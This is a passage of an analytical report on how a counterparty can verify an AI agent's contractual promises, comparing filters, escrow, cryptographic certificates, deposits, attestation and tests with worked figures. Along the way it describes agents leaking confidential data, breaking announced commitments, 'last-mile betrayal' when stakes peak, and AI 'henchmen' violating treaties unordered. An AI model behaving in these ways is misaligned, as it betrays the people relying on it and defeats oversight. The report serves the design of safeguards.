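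The manufacturer could also have another model read outgoing messages and stop those that hint at the figures. This would make leaks less likely, but it would not prove that none will occur. If the agent attempts a leak in 1 of 200 conversations and the filter catches 95% of attempts, a leak gets through in 1 of 4,000 conversations, which is still nearly five times the rate that clause A allows.

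### Smart contracts and policy certificates

A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds money and pays it out according to its code. *The Agent Economy* (2026) argues that agents need such programs because nobody can sue an agent, and presents the smart contract as agreement, escrow holder and court in one. *ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard for this kind of escrow. The client locks up the payment, the provider submits the work, and a single evaluator decides whether the job is complete. If the job expires, the client gets a refund, which would cause the same problem for clause B as the travel contract's refund rule.

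*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) examines a working system in which every job settles through one shared escrow contract. This is convenient, but a fault in that contract could affect every job at once.

A smart contract could hold the money for clause B, but it couldn't enforce clause A, because it controls only what happens on its blockchain, not the manufacturer's email. Even for clause B, somebody has to report that the units have arrived. In *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices*, Sun, Stephenson and colleagues (2023) point out that a commitment can be fully credible even when its inputs misrepresent the world.

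Gabbay (2026), in *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, proposes attaching a short cryptographic proof to an agent's action. A program first translates the policy into an expression that equals zero exactly when the action complies. For an order of q units charged to account a, the condition could be

(q − 1,000)² + (a − a₀)² = 0,

where a₀ is the agreed account. Squares can't be negative, so the sum is zero only if both the quantity and the account are right. Multiplying two expressions instead of adding them means that at least one condition must hold. The agent then proves that it has data satisfying the equation. With a zero-knowledge proof, the supplier could confirm that an order is within the agent's spending limit without learning the limit.

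Gabbay states that such a certificate proves only the translated rule. It doesn't show that the policy was wise or that the translating program is free of bugs. Certificates also work only if the recipient refuses actions without one. The supplier would refuse an order without a certificate, but a rival receiving the supplier's prices has no reason to ask for one. To protect clause A, the check would have to happen before the message leaves the manufacturer.

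### Faulty code and faulty specifications

Proofs about a blockchain program can prevent some losses but not others. The DAO, an investment fund that ran as a smart contract on the Ethereum blockchain, lost about $50 million to attackers in 2016, a few months after it opened. The contract paid out a withdrawal before reducing the investor's balance, so an attacker's program could request the same money repeatedly before the first withdrawal had finished. The developers hadn't intended this, and trying to prove that nobody could withdraw more than their balance would have exposed the error. Ethereum's community later overrode the result by changing the ledger to return the money.

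Terra collapsed in 2022 even though its code followed its rules throughout. Terra's coin, UST, was supposed to stay at one dollar because holders could always exchange it for a dollar's worth of a second coin, LUNA. When people lost confidence in both coins, holders rushed to exchange UST. The system issued more and more LUNA, LUNA's price fell, and about $45 billion of market value disappeared in under a week. The exchange rule could keep UST at a dollar only as long as people were willing to buy LUNA.

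Clause B could fail in either way. The code could have a fault that makes the gate pay twice when the carrier sends its delivery message twice, and a proof could rule out that fault. But if the contract promises 400,000 units of a coin that should be worth one euro each, and the coin collapses in May, the gate would pay exactly what the contract specified and the supplier would receive coins worth almost nothing. Holding the escrow in euros at a bank can prevent this loss, which a proof about the code can't do.

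### How large a deposit has to be

Where a gate can't block a breach, a deposit can make it unprofitable. Let g be what the manufacturer would gain from the breach, D the deposit, and d the probability that someone detects and proves the breach. On average, breaking the promise brings in g − dD. It doesn't pay when

dD > g.

If a rival would pay 30,000 euros for the cost sheet and the probability of detection is 50%, the deposit must be more than 60,000 euros.

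Detection is the difficult part for clause A. If the chance of detection is 10%, the deposit must exceed 300,000 euros, and at 2% it must exceed 1.5 million, far more than the order is worth. The supplier can improve its chance of detecting a leak by giving each customer a copy with slightly different figures, so that a leaked copy identifies its source. In *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026), a smart contract pays the user when an appointed verifier reports a violation. One of its rules requires every payment to go to an approved merchant and stay below a cap. Unlike a price disclosed in private, a payment that breaks this rule can be identified from its merchant and amount, so d is close to 1 and a deposit slightly larger than the gain is enough.

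The gain from breaking the promise may also be much larger than expected. Sun and colleagues warn that monitoring and penalties are not enough when rare opportunities offer very large payoffs, and cite losses of $20 million. A deposit of 60,000 euros deters the manufacturer from accepting 30,000 euros for the sheet, but not from accepting 200,000.

The deposit offers the supplier little compensation. If half of all breaches are detected, the supplier would recover an average of 30,000 euros per breach, which lowers its loss from 450,000 to 420,000 euros and the confidence it needs from 90% to about 89%. The deposit's main benefit is to give the manufacturer a reason to prevent a breach. The manufacturer needs a neutral judge, because a supplier that receives the deposit after a leak could profit from a false accusation.

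### Whom a deposit deters

A deposit deters the operator, because the operator would lose the money and can change the system. The manufacturer might restrict who can see the sheet, test new models more carefully or tell its purchasing manager not to override clause A. The model itself loses nothing. As *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* puts it, an agent "faces no real consequences" for breaking rules. A deposit also can't directly stop the agent from leaking information by mistake.

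An agent may still respond to a loss that its instructions describe. Tewolde's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* reports experiments in which six language models played games where each player gains by exploiting the others. On a scale where 0 means that everyone defects and 1 means full cooperation, the models averaged 0.072 without any mechanism. When they could agree on contracts that moved payoffs between players depending on their actions, the average rose to 0.801. Showing players one another's past conduct instead raised the average only to 0.321, and adding more history lowered it to 0.227.

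These contracts changed the models' choices without changing their values. In Shi and colleagues' games, which had no such penalties, models often did not do what they had announced. Tewolde's players saw the payoffs as their own, but a purchasing agent may not see the manufacturer's deposit that way. The operator should at least state the penalty in the agent's instructions. Allen and colleagues expect penalties to be useful where developers design agents to be rational, and note that agents respond less well than people to vague rules.

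The operator's legal liability works much like a deposit. *The Agent Economy* is right that nobody can sue the agent, but the supplier can sue the manufacturer. Let H be the damages that the manufacturer would expect to pay after someone proves a breach, and V the future business it would lose. A breach doesn't pay when

d(D + H + V) > g.

With H at 25,000 euros and V at 10,000, a deposit of just over 25,000 euros is enough in the earlier example.

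The supplier shouldn't rely too heavily on the manufacturer's reputation. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) models an agent that earns more as its reputation grows but can take a one-off gain by cheating. Reputation does little to restrain a firm that is about to leave the market or can return under another name. Liability also has weaknesses, because a court case takes time and the manufacturer may be insolvent by the end of it. But damages can reflect the supplier's actual loss, which may be far more than the deposit, so the contract should not make the deposit the supplier's only remedy.

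### Whether a blocked agent has committed itself

If the gate works, the sheet stays secret and the order arrives, which is what the supplier wanted. A blocked agent hasn't committed itself in the sense of keeping a goal, just as a prisoner who stays in a cell hasn't promised to stay. The agent may try to leak the sheet every day and fail. But there is still a commitment in the public sense, because the manufacturer signed the contract and agreed to run its agent behind the gate.

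The objection matters in practice wherever the gate leaves a gap. Ciliberto and colleagues warn that an agent that optimises within the terms exploits the places where they differ from the intended protection. If the formal rule permits an email that hints at the price of a bearing, an agent disposed to keep confidences might still refuse to send it, while an agent held back only by the gate would have no reason to refuse. This difference hardly matters for clause B, or for clause A if the sheet never reaches the agent. But if the agent reads the sheet and can still write freely to other people, the supplier again depends on the model's dispositions.

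## Comparing the forms of evidence for one contract

No gate covers every part of a contract, so the supplier will probably need to combine several forms of evidence. The table compares them on the five questions a counterparty has to answer and on four practical points. It uses the costs calculated earlier for this contract.

| Evidence | Does the commitment exist? | What are its terms? | Is it the same system? | Does it govern conduct? | Will it last? | Access needed | Cost | Who must be trusted | Would a breach be noticed? |
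|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural tests | As a general habit | No answer | Only the tested copy | Yes, as a rate | Until the next change | A copy of the whole system | About $6,800 for 57,000 short trials | The tester | No |
| Interpretability audit | Perhaps | No answer | Only the examined weights | Weak evidence | Until the weights change | Weights and memory files | A few dollars a run, plus tools | The auditor | No |
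| Training-data disclosure | As general traits | No answer | Only with a proof of training | Weak evidence | Until retraining | Data and training records | From 1.3% of training to 1,000 times a plain step | The developer and whoever reads the data | No |
| Attestation or proofs of inference | No answer | Only if the clause is among the hashed files | Yes | No answer | Until the next restart | Suitable hardware or a proving service | Little, or about $550 for 2,000 proofs | The chip's maker, or the proof system | Only a change of system |
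| Signed record | Yes, publicly | Yes | No answer | No answer | Yes | A copy | Cents | Key holders and the timestamp authority | Only tampering |
| Test with and without the record | Yes, as an effect of the note | In part | Only the tested copy | Yes, as a difference | Until the next change | The system and its logs | From about $240 | The tester | No |
| Enforcement gate with escrow | Yes | The formal ones | Doesn't matter | It controls actions instead | Until the contract closes | Control of every outgoing channel | Unmeasured, plus 5,900 euros in interest | The gate's host, the checker and the tool descriptions | Blocked attempts only |

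No single form of evidence is enough to answer all five questions. Tests, audits and training data can each give the supplier a reason to withdraw, but none can show that the agent will comply with clause A in every situation it covers.

Attestation is of little use by itself, but without it the supplier can't be sure that any result about the model applies to the system that receives the sheet. A signed record doesn't prevent a breach, but it is so easy to keep that the parties should have one. Only the gate stops a breach, and it works only for terms that the parties can define and actions that they can route through it.

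### The supplier's decision

Clause A can fail in four ways. The wrong system may act, the right system may act without the record in view, or it may see the record and not follow it. The sheet may also get out by another route, such as an employee's email, without anyone noticing in time to stop it. If these have probabilities w, r, d and u, the chance that the promise fails is at most

w + r + d + u.

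This bound holds even if the failures are related. When two of them tend to happen together, the true figure is lower than the sum.

Suppose the supplier has a signed copy of both clauses, a clean test report and the manufacturer's word about which model it runs. Clause A is in a memory file. The cautious method justifies a figure of 10% for d after 57,000 clean trials for clause A and 29 for clause B. The other numbers are illustrative.

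| What goes wrong | Clause A | Clause B |
|---|---|---|
| A different model or configuration acts (w) | 3% | 1% |
| The agent doesn't retrieve the record (r) | 8% | 15% |
| The agent isn't disposed to follow the record (d) | 10% | 10% |
| Another breach goes unnoticed until too late (u) | 4% | 0% |
| Total, at most | 25% | 26% |

The figure for retrieval is higher in clause B because the agent must remember to act weeks later, which current models do unreliably. The last entry is zero because the supplier will be able to see a missed order in its order book by 1 July.

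The supplier can therefore count on only a 75% chance that the agent keeps clause A and a 49% chance that it keeps both clauses. The supplier wanted 90% for both, which requires about 95% for each. Halving every estimated risk would raise the figure for both clauses to about 75%, which is still below the target, so the conclusion doesn't depend on the exact numbers.

The next table shows the totals after one improvement at a time.

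| Improvement | Clause A | Clause B |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation at every restart | 22.5% | 25.5% |
| About twice as many clean trials | 20% | 21% |
| Clause A in the system message; a scheduler for clause B | 18% | 13% |
| A gate: the agent never sees the sheet; escrow with an automatic order | 3% | 2% |

The gate helps most with both clauses. For clause A, it replaces the four risks with the risk that the gate or its host fails, or that the fixed question reveals more than the parties intended. For clause B, the main remaining risk is a false delivery report. If no gate is available, the best single step, and one of the easiest, is to make sure the agent has the terms in view when it needs them.

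With every improvement except the gate, the risk of breaching clause A would fall to at most 10.5%. The chance of keeping the clause would then be at least 89.5%, below the 95% that each clause needs to bring the chance of keeping both to 90%. Most of the remaining risk comes from the agent's disposition and from leaks that don't involve the agent.

If the manufacturer's agent has to read the sheet, the supplier could limit how long the agent keeps it. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) gives the example of an AI system that becomes more trustworthy by credibly committing to erase private information. If the agent deleted the sheet after 20 conversations instead of using it in 2,000, the same 57,000 clean trials would support a figure of about 0.1% for d. The record would also need to stay in view only briefly. With r at 1%, the total for clause A would be about 8%. The supplier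 would need evidence that the sheet had been deleted, including from backups and stored conversations.

A calculation in money shows where to spend first. Let a and b be the chances that clauses A and B fail, and suppose they fail independently. If a missed order would cost the supplier 30,000 euros in unsold stock, its expected gain is

(1 − a)[50,000(1 − b) − 30,000b] − 450,000a.

With a at 25% and b at 26%, this is a loss of about 91,000 euros. With the two gates, it is a gain of about 33,000 euros, so the supplier should pay no more than that for them. Ciliberto and colleagues have not measured what such a contract would cost. They want future evaluations to include the cost of writing it and running the controls. They also want evaluations to report completed tasks alongside violations, because a gate that rejects everything would prevent all violations but complete no tasks.

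If the supplier could win the order without showing the sheet, clause B would need only a 37.5% chance of success to be worth relying on, so 74% would be more than enough. Nearly all of the verification budget should therefore go to clause A.

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), of Google DeepMind, divide delegated tasks in a similar way in *Intelligent AI Delegation*. They write that a task whose result is easy to check can go to an untrusted agent, while one that is hard to check needs a trusted agent or expensive oversight. They also want stricter limits on irreversible actions, such as sending an external email. By both criteria, clause B is the safer promise to accept from an agent that the supplier doesn't trust.

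### What records and weights can establish

For a few cents, a signed record can prove that a promise was made, what its terms were and when it was made, but it gives almost no evidence of how the agent will act. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with an experiment in which two copies of a model played a board game. Each had to pay a chip of the right colour for every square it crossed, and often didn't have one. The two could agree that one would pay for some of the other's later moves, but nothing enforced the agreement.

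The form of the agreement was the same for all six models, but the share of promised payments that didn't arrive ranged from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen-3-30B, with an average of 32%. Some of the players that didn't pay had run out of chips. Even so, a counterparty could have predicted payment far better by knowing which model it faced than by reading the agreement.

The researchers then let the players negotiate a contract before the game. In one version, software turned the terms into a structured list and carried out the payments automatically. In another, the terms stayed in ordinary language and a judging model decided at each move whether they applied. On boards where each player needed the other, both players reached the goal 79% of the time with the automatic contract, 61% with no contract and 46% with the ordinary-language one.

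The ordinary-language contracts covered about as many squares as the automatic ones, but players with them proposed fewer than half as many further deals and usually cited the contract as their reason for not trading. The risk for the supplier is that a loosely worded confidentiality clause may leave both sides thinking they have settled more than they have. These differences are rough, because most models played each board only once, and always against a copy of themselves.

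Evidence about the weights has the great advantage of bearing directly on conduct. A supplier would like to have a figure such as Haiku's 1%. But that rate comes from one game, and Shi and colleagues found that the same model can be honest in one game and break most of its announcements in another. Obtaining such a figure also requires access, and the figure stops being valid when the developer updates the model. Because it describes a general trait, it can't show whether the agent owes the supplier 30 or 90 days of silence.

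### Cases that favour weights

Some promises are hard to write as formal rules. Suppose the supplier also wants the manufacturer not to use the cost sheet against it, for instance to work out how far it could push down the supplier's price next year. Nobody can list every such use in advance, so an agent with a reliable sense of fair dealing would be more useful here than any gate.

Ciliberto and colleagues would leave such a clause to an expert, such as a fixed model with a fixed prompt whose verdict both parties accept. They concede that someone could write the evidence to win a favourable verdict, so they suggest testing the expert on borderline and hostile cases before signing, fixing what evidence it receives and limiting repeated attempts. The contract would still depend on a model's trained judgement, but the parties can take their time testing the expert, and it is not competing for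 an order.

Fixed rules also handle unforeseen events badly. Suppose a bearing fails and a safety authority asks the manufacturer for material details that appear only in the sheet. Clause A uses the word "nobody", so a gate would block the reply. An agent with good judgement might contact the supplier and explain the delay to the authority. Leskelä expects simple automatic commitments to be easy to read from outside but unable to represent most interesting contracts. Leskelä's example is automated nuclear control systems, where unforeseen details such as odd weather led to near-launches. Wyse and colleagues also expect precise contracts to do less well where the parties can't foresee every outcome.

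But an agent that uses its own judgement can also find reasons to disclose. If it is free to make an exception for the authority, it might make one for a sister company in financial trouble. The supplier can deal with many surprises more safely by naming someone who can sign a release within hours. The supplier then keeps the decision, and the agent only has to recognise when to ask.

The manufacturer, as operator, can also withhold the record from the model by removing clause A from the system message. A trained habit of discretion may then be all that remains. That habit is least dependable against the operator, so this argument for weights is weaker than it seems. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) tells Anthropic's models to follow an operator's unusual instructions if there is plausibly a legitimate business reason. "Send supplier costs to our sister company"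 could easily qualify if the model has never seen clause A. An attested hash of the instructions would protect the supplier better.

Weights therefore have their clearest advantage where the parties can't write the promise down precisely. Clause A is mostly precise, except about what counts as a hint about a price.

### Who favours which approach

Ciliberto and colleagues want an arrangement that requires no trust in the agent, where "nobody trusts the counterparty, and everybody trusts an open mechanism". They also would not rely on reading the agent's reasoning, because the value of doing so depends on how much of it is visible and accurate. They accept that monitoring can reveal risks that the contract left out.

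That position is convincing for payments and for documents the agent never needs to read, but weaker for open-ended work, where writing the contract may take more judgement than doing the job.

Writers on multipolar AI, meaning a future with several powerful systems and none in control, see more promise in inspecting the networks themselves. One hopeful view is that an advanced system may be able to scrutinise another system's network more easily than the network's owner can hide intentions in it. Leskelä considers a similar path, in which early systems are very capable but poor at making credible commitments, and later ones are redesigned to be more transparent because transparency brings more trade. But Leskelä most doubts that inspecting a system can predict its behaviour when one side is much more capable than the other.

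*Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) suggests that agents built on language models could make commitments based on their values instead of revealing source code. It leaves open how to stop an agent from falsely claiming principles, which is a version of the supplier's problem.

Among developers, Anthropic gives the fullest argument for trained character. Askell and colleagues generally prefer good values and judgement to strict rules, because rules fail in situations their authors didn't expect and because narrow training can affect a model's wider behaviour. They admit that judgement comes "at some expense of predictability, transparency, and evaluability", all of which a counterparty needs.

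Anthropic also says rules make more sense when errors are very costly, when judgement may not be robust enough, or when the lack of a firm commitment would invite manipulation. Clause A meets all three conditions, because a leak would cost 450,000 euros, models often give in to a manager's instructions, and a rival has a reason to try persuasion. By Anthropic's criteria, the supplier should therefore ask for a rule.

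The constitution gives the supplier some protection, since Claude is meant to be honest and considerate towards the other side in a negotiation, though not to represent that side's interests. Claude is also meant to treat instructions from anyone other than the developer, operator or user as information, so a request from the supplier binds the agent only if the manufacturer adopts it. The constitution covers general-access models but not every specialised one, and Anthropic expects to revise it in important ways.

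### Combining a tested habit with signed terms

A general habit and a specific text can make up for each other's weaknesses. In *Treaty-Following AI*, Maas and Olasunkanmi propose this combination for states. A state's AI agents would follow their government's instructions but refuse any action that violates a designated treaty. Training and the surrounding software would dispose the agents to obey the treaty, which would supply the terms. The proposal builds on an earlier one for law-following AI, which would give agents a general motivation to obey the law instead of hard-coding each command.

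*Mind The Gap* (2026) identifies a technical gap in the plan: it assumes that the model can reflect on a legal question and then decide to refuse. The supplier could test that assumption for its own contract. A combined design might go like this:

1. The developer trains the model to honour any signed terms that appear in a reserved part of its instructions.
2. An independent tester checks the habit on many invented contracts, with and without the terms in place.
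3. The supplier and the manufacturer sign clauses A and B and put them in the reserved part.
4. Attestation shows that the tested model is running with that exact text.
5. A gate controls whatever the parties can define precisely, such as the payment and the list of permitted recipients.

Many counterparties could share the cost of step 2, since the habit isn't specific to one cost sheet. If 100 suppliers split the price of 57,000 trials, each would pay about $68. The invented contracts would have to cover very different subjects and pressures, because good conduct in one setting may not carry over to another. The supplier should still add a few secret cases of its own.

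Leskelä also expects that different approaches could overlap to cover one another's weaknesses, though less so when the main weakness is cost. This combination is affordable because its most expensive parts can be reused. A gap remains where the agent reads the sheet and writes freely to others, because the gate's rules can't cover every hint and the habit will only probably hold.

A less demanding combination uses past conduct to decide how much freedom an agent gets. Tomašev and colleagues would cap transactions and require oversight for agents with little record of reliability, then relax the limits as trust grows. The supplier could start by showing only the least sensitive lines of the sheet. But an agent can build a good record by accepting only easy tasks, and *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes "last-mile betrayal", in which an agent behaves well until the stakes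 are highest. Good conduct with ten harmless lines is therefore limited evidence of how the agent will treat the one line a rival would pay for.

### Different kinds of counterparty

A consumer usually can't test a company's agent or negotiate its instructions. If a shop's chatbot promises an 80-euro refund, a signed receipt with the amount and date is more useful than any audit, because the consumer can see whether the money arrives and has an easy claim if it doesn't. A promise to keep medical details private is much harder to verify, so the consumer has to rely on published tests by an independent body, limits on what the chatbot can send, and the company's legal liability. Ciliberto and colleagues hope that reviewed contract templates will make enforcement affordable for people and small organisations, but note that this also depends on the terms the gates' hosts offer.

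A large firm has more bargaining power than the supplier and can spread the costs over many deals, so it can demand a frozen model, its own auditor and joint tests with the other side's agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends that organisations also agree on a shared vocabulary, because words such as "deadline" or "authorised" can have different meanings in two companies' systems. It suggests agreeing on arbitrators, standards of evidence and cancellation periods in advance. A cancellation period would help a large buyer with clause B, but clause A would still need a gate because cancelling wouldn't bring back a leaked document.

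States can rarely rely on a court or an escrow agent with authority over both of them. Inspection is also harder, because the monitoring that would prove compliance may reveal military or intelligence secrets. A trained disposition is therefore more attractive, since it could reduce the need for such inspection.

Maas and Olasunkanmi stress the danger of AI "henchmen", agents that break a treaty because this benefits their state, even though nobody ordered them to. The state can then deny responsibility, and other governments can't tell whether the denial is true. Human officials may refuse an unlawful order or tell the press, but a loyal agent without legal limits would be less likely to do either. Maas and Olasunkanmi also cite experiments in which machine agents complied with requests to cheat far more often than people did. A state should therefore ask for evidence about every agent the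 treaty covers, not only the ones shown to inspectors. A signed treaty establishes the terms but gives little assurance about undeclared agents.

An AI counterparty can check signatures and short proofs in a fraction of a second and read every line of a log, but it may also be easier to deceive with a well-written message. *Trust Without Trusting* (2026) cites research on the limits of relying on a language model alone for security procedures, which is a reason to run the checks in ordinary software and give the model only the results.

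AI systems may also differ in how well they can judge each other. Leskelä suggests that one agent could trust another because they share many components, and that two strangers could deal through a third agent linked to both. For example, A and C could deal through B if A can verify B and B can verify C. Tomašev and colleagues describe a similar chain in which each agent signs a report on the one it supervises. The original party then has to trust that the supervisor is both honest and able to check the agent below it.

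*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* warns that stronger commitments between AI systems can also support extortion and remove the chance to back down. Leskelä expects threats to be harder to verify than offers, because the target has little reason to help. Simple automatic devices are an exception, since the target can understand them without cooperating. An AI counterparty therefore has reason to examine evidence for a promise such as clause A, but not to help another system prove that a threat is real.
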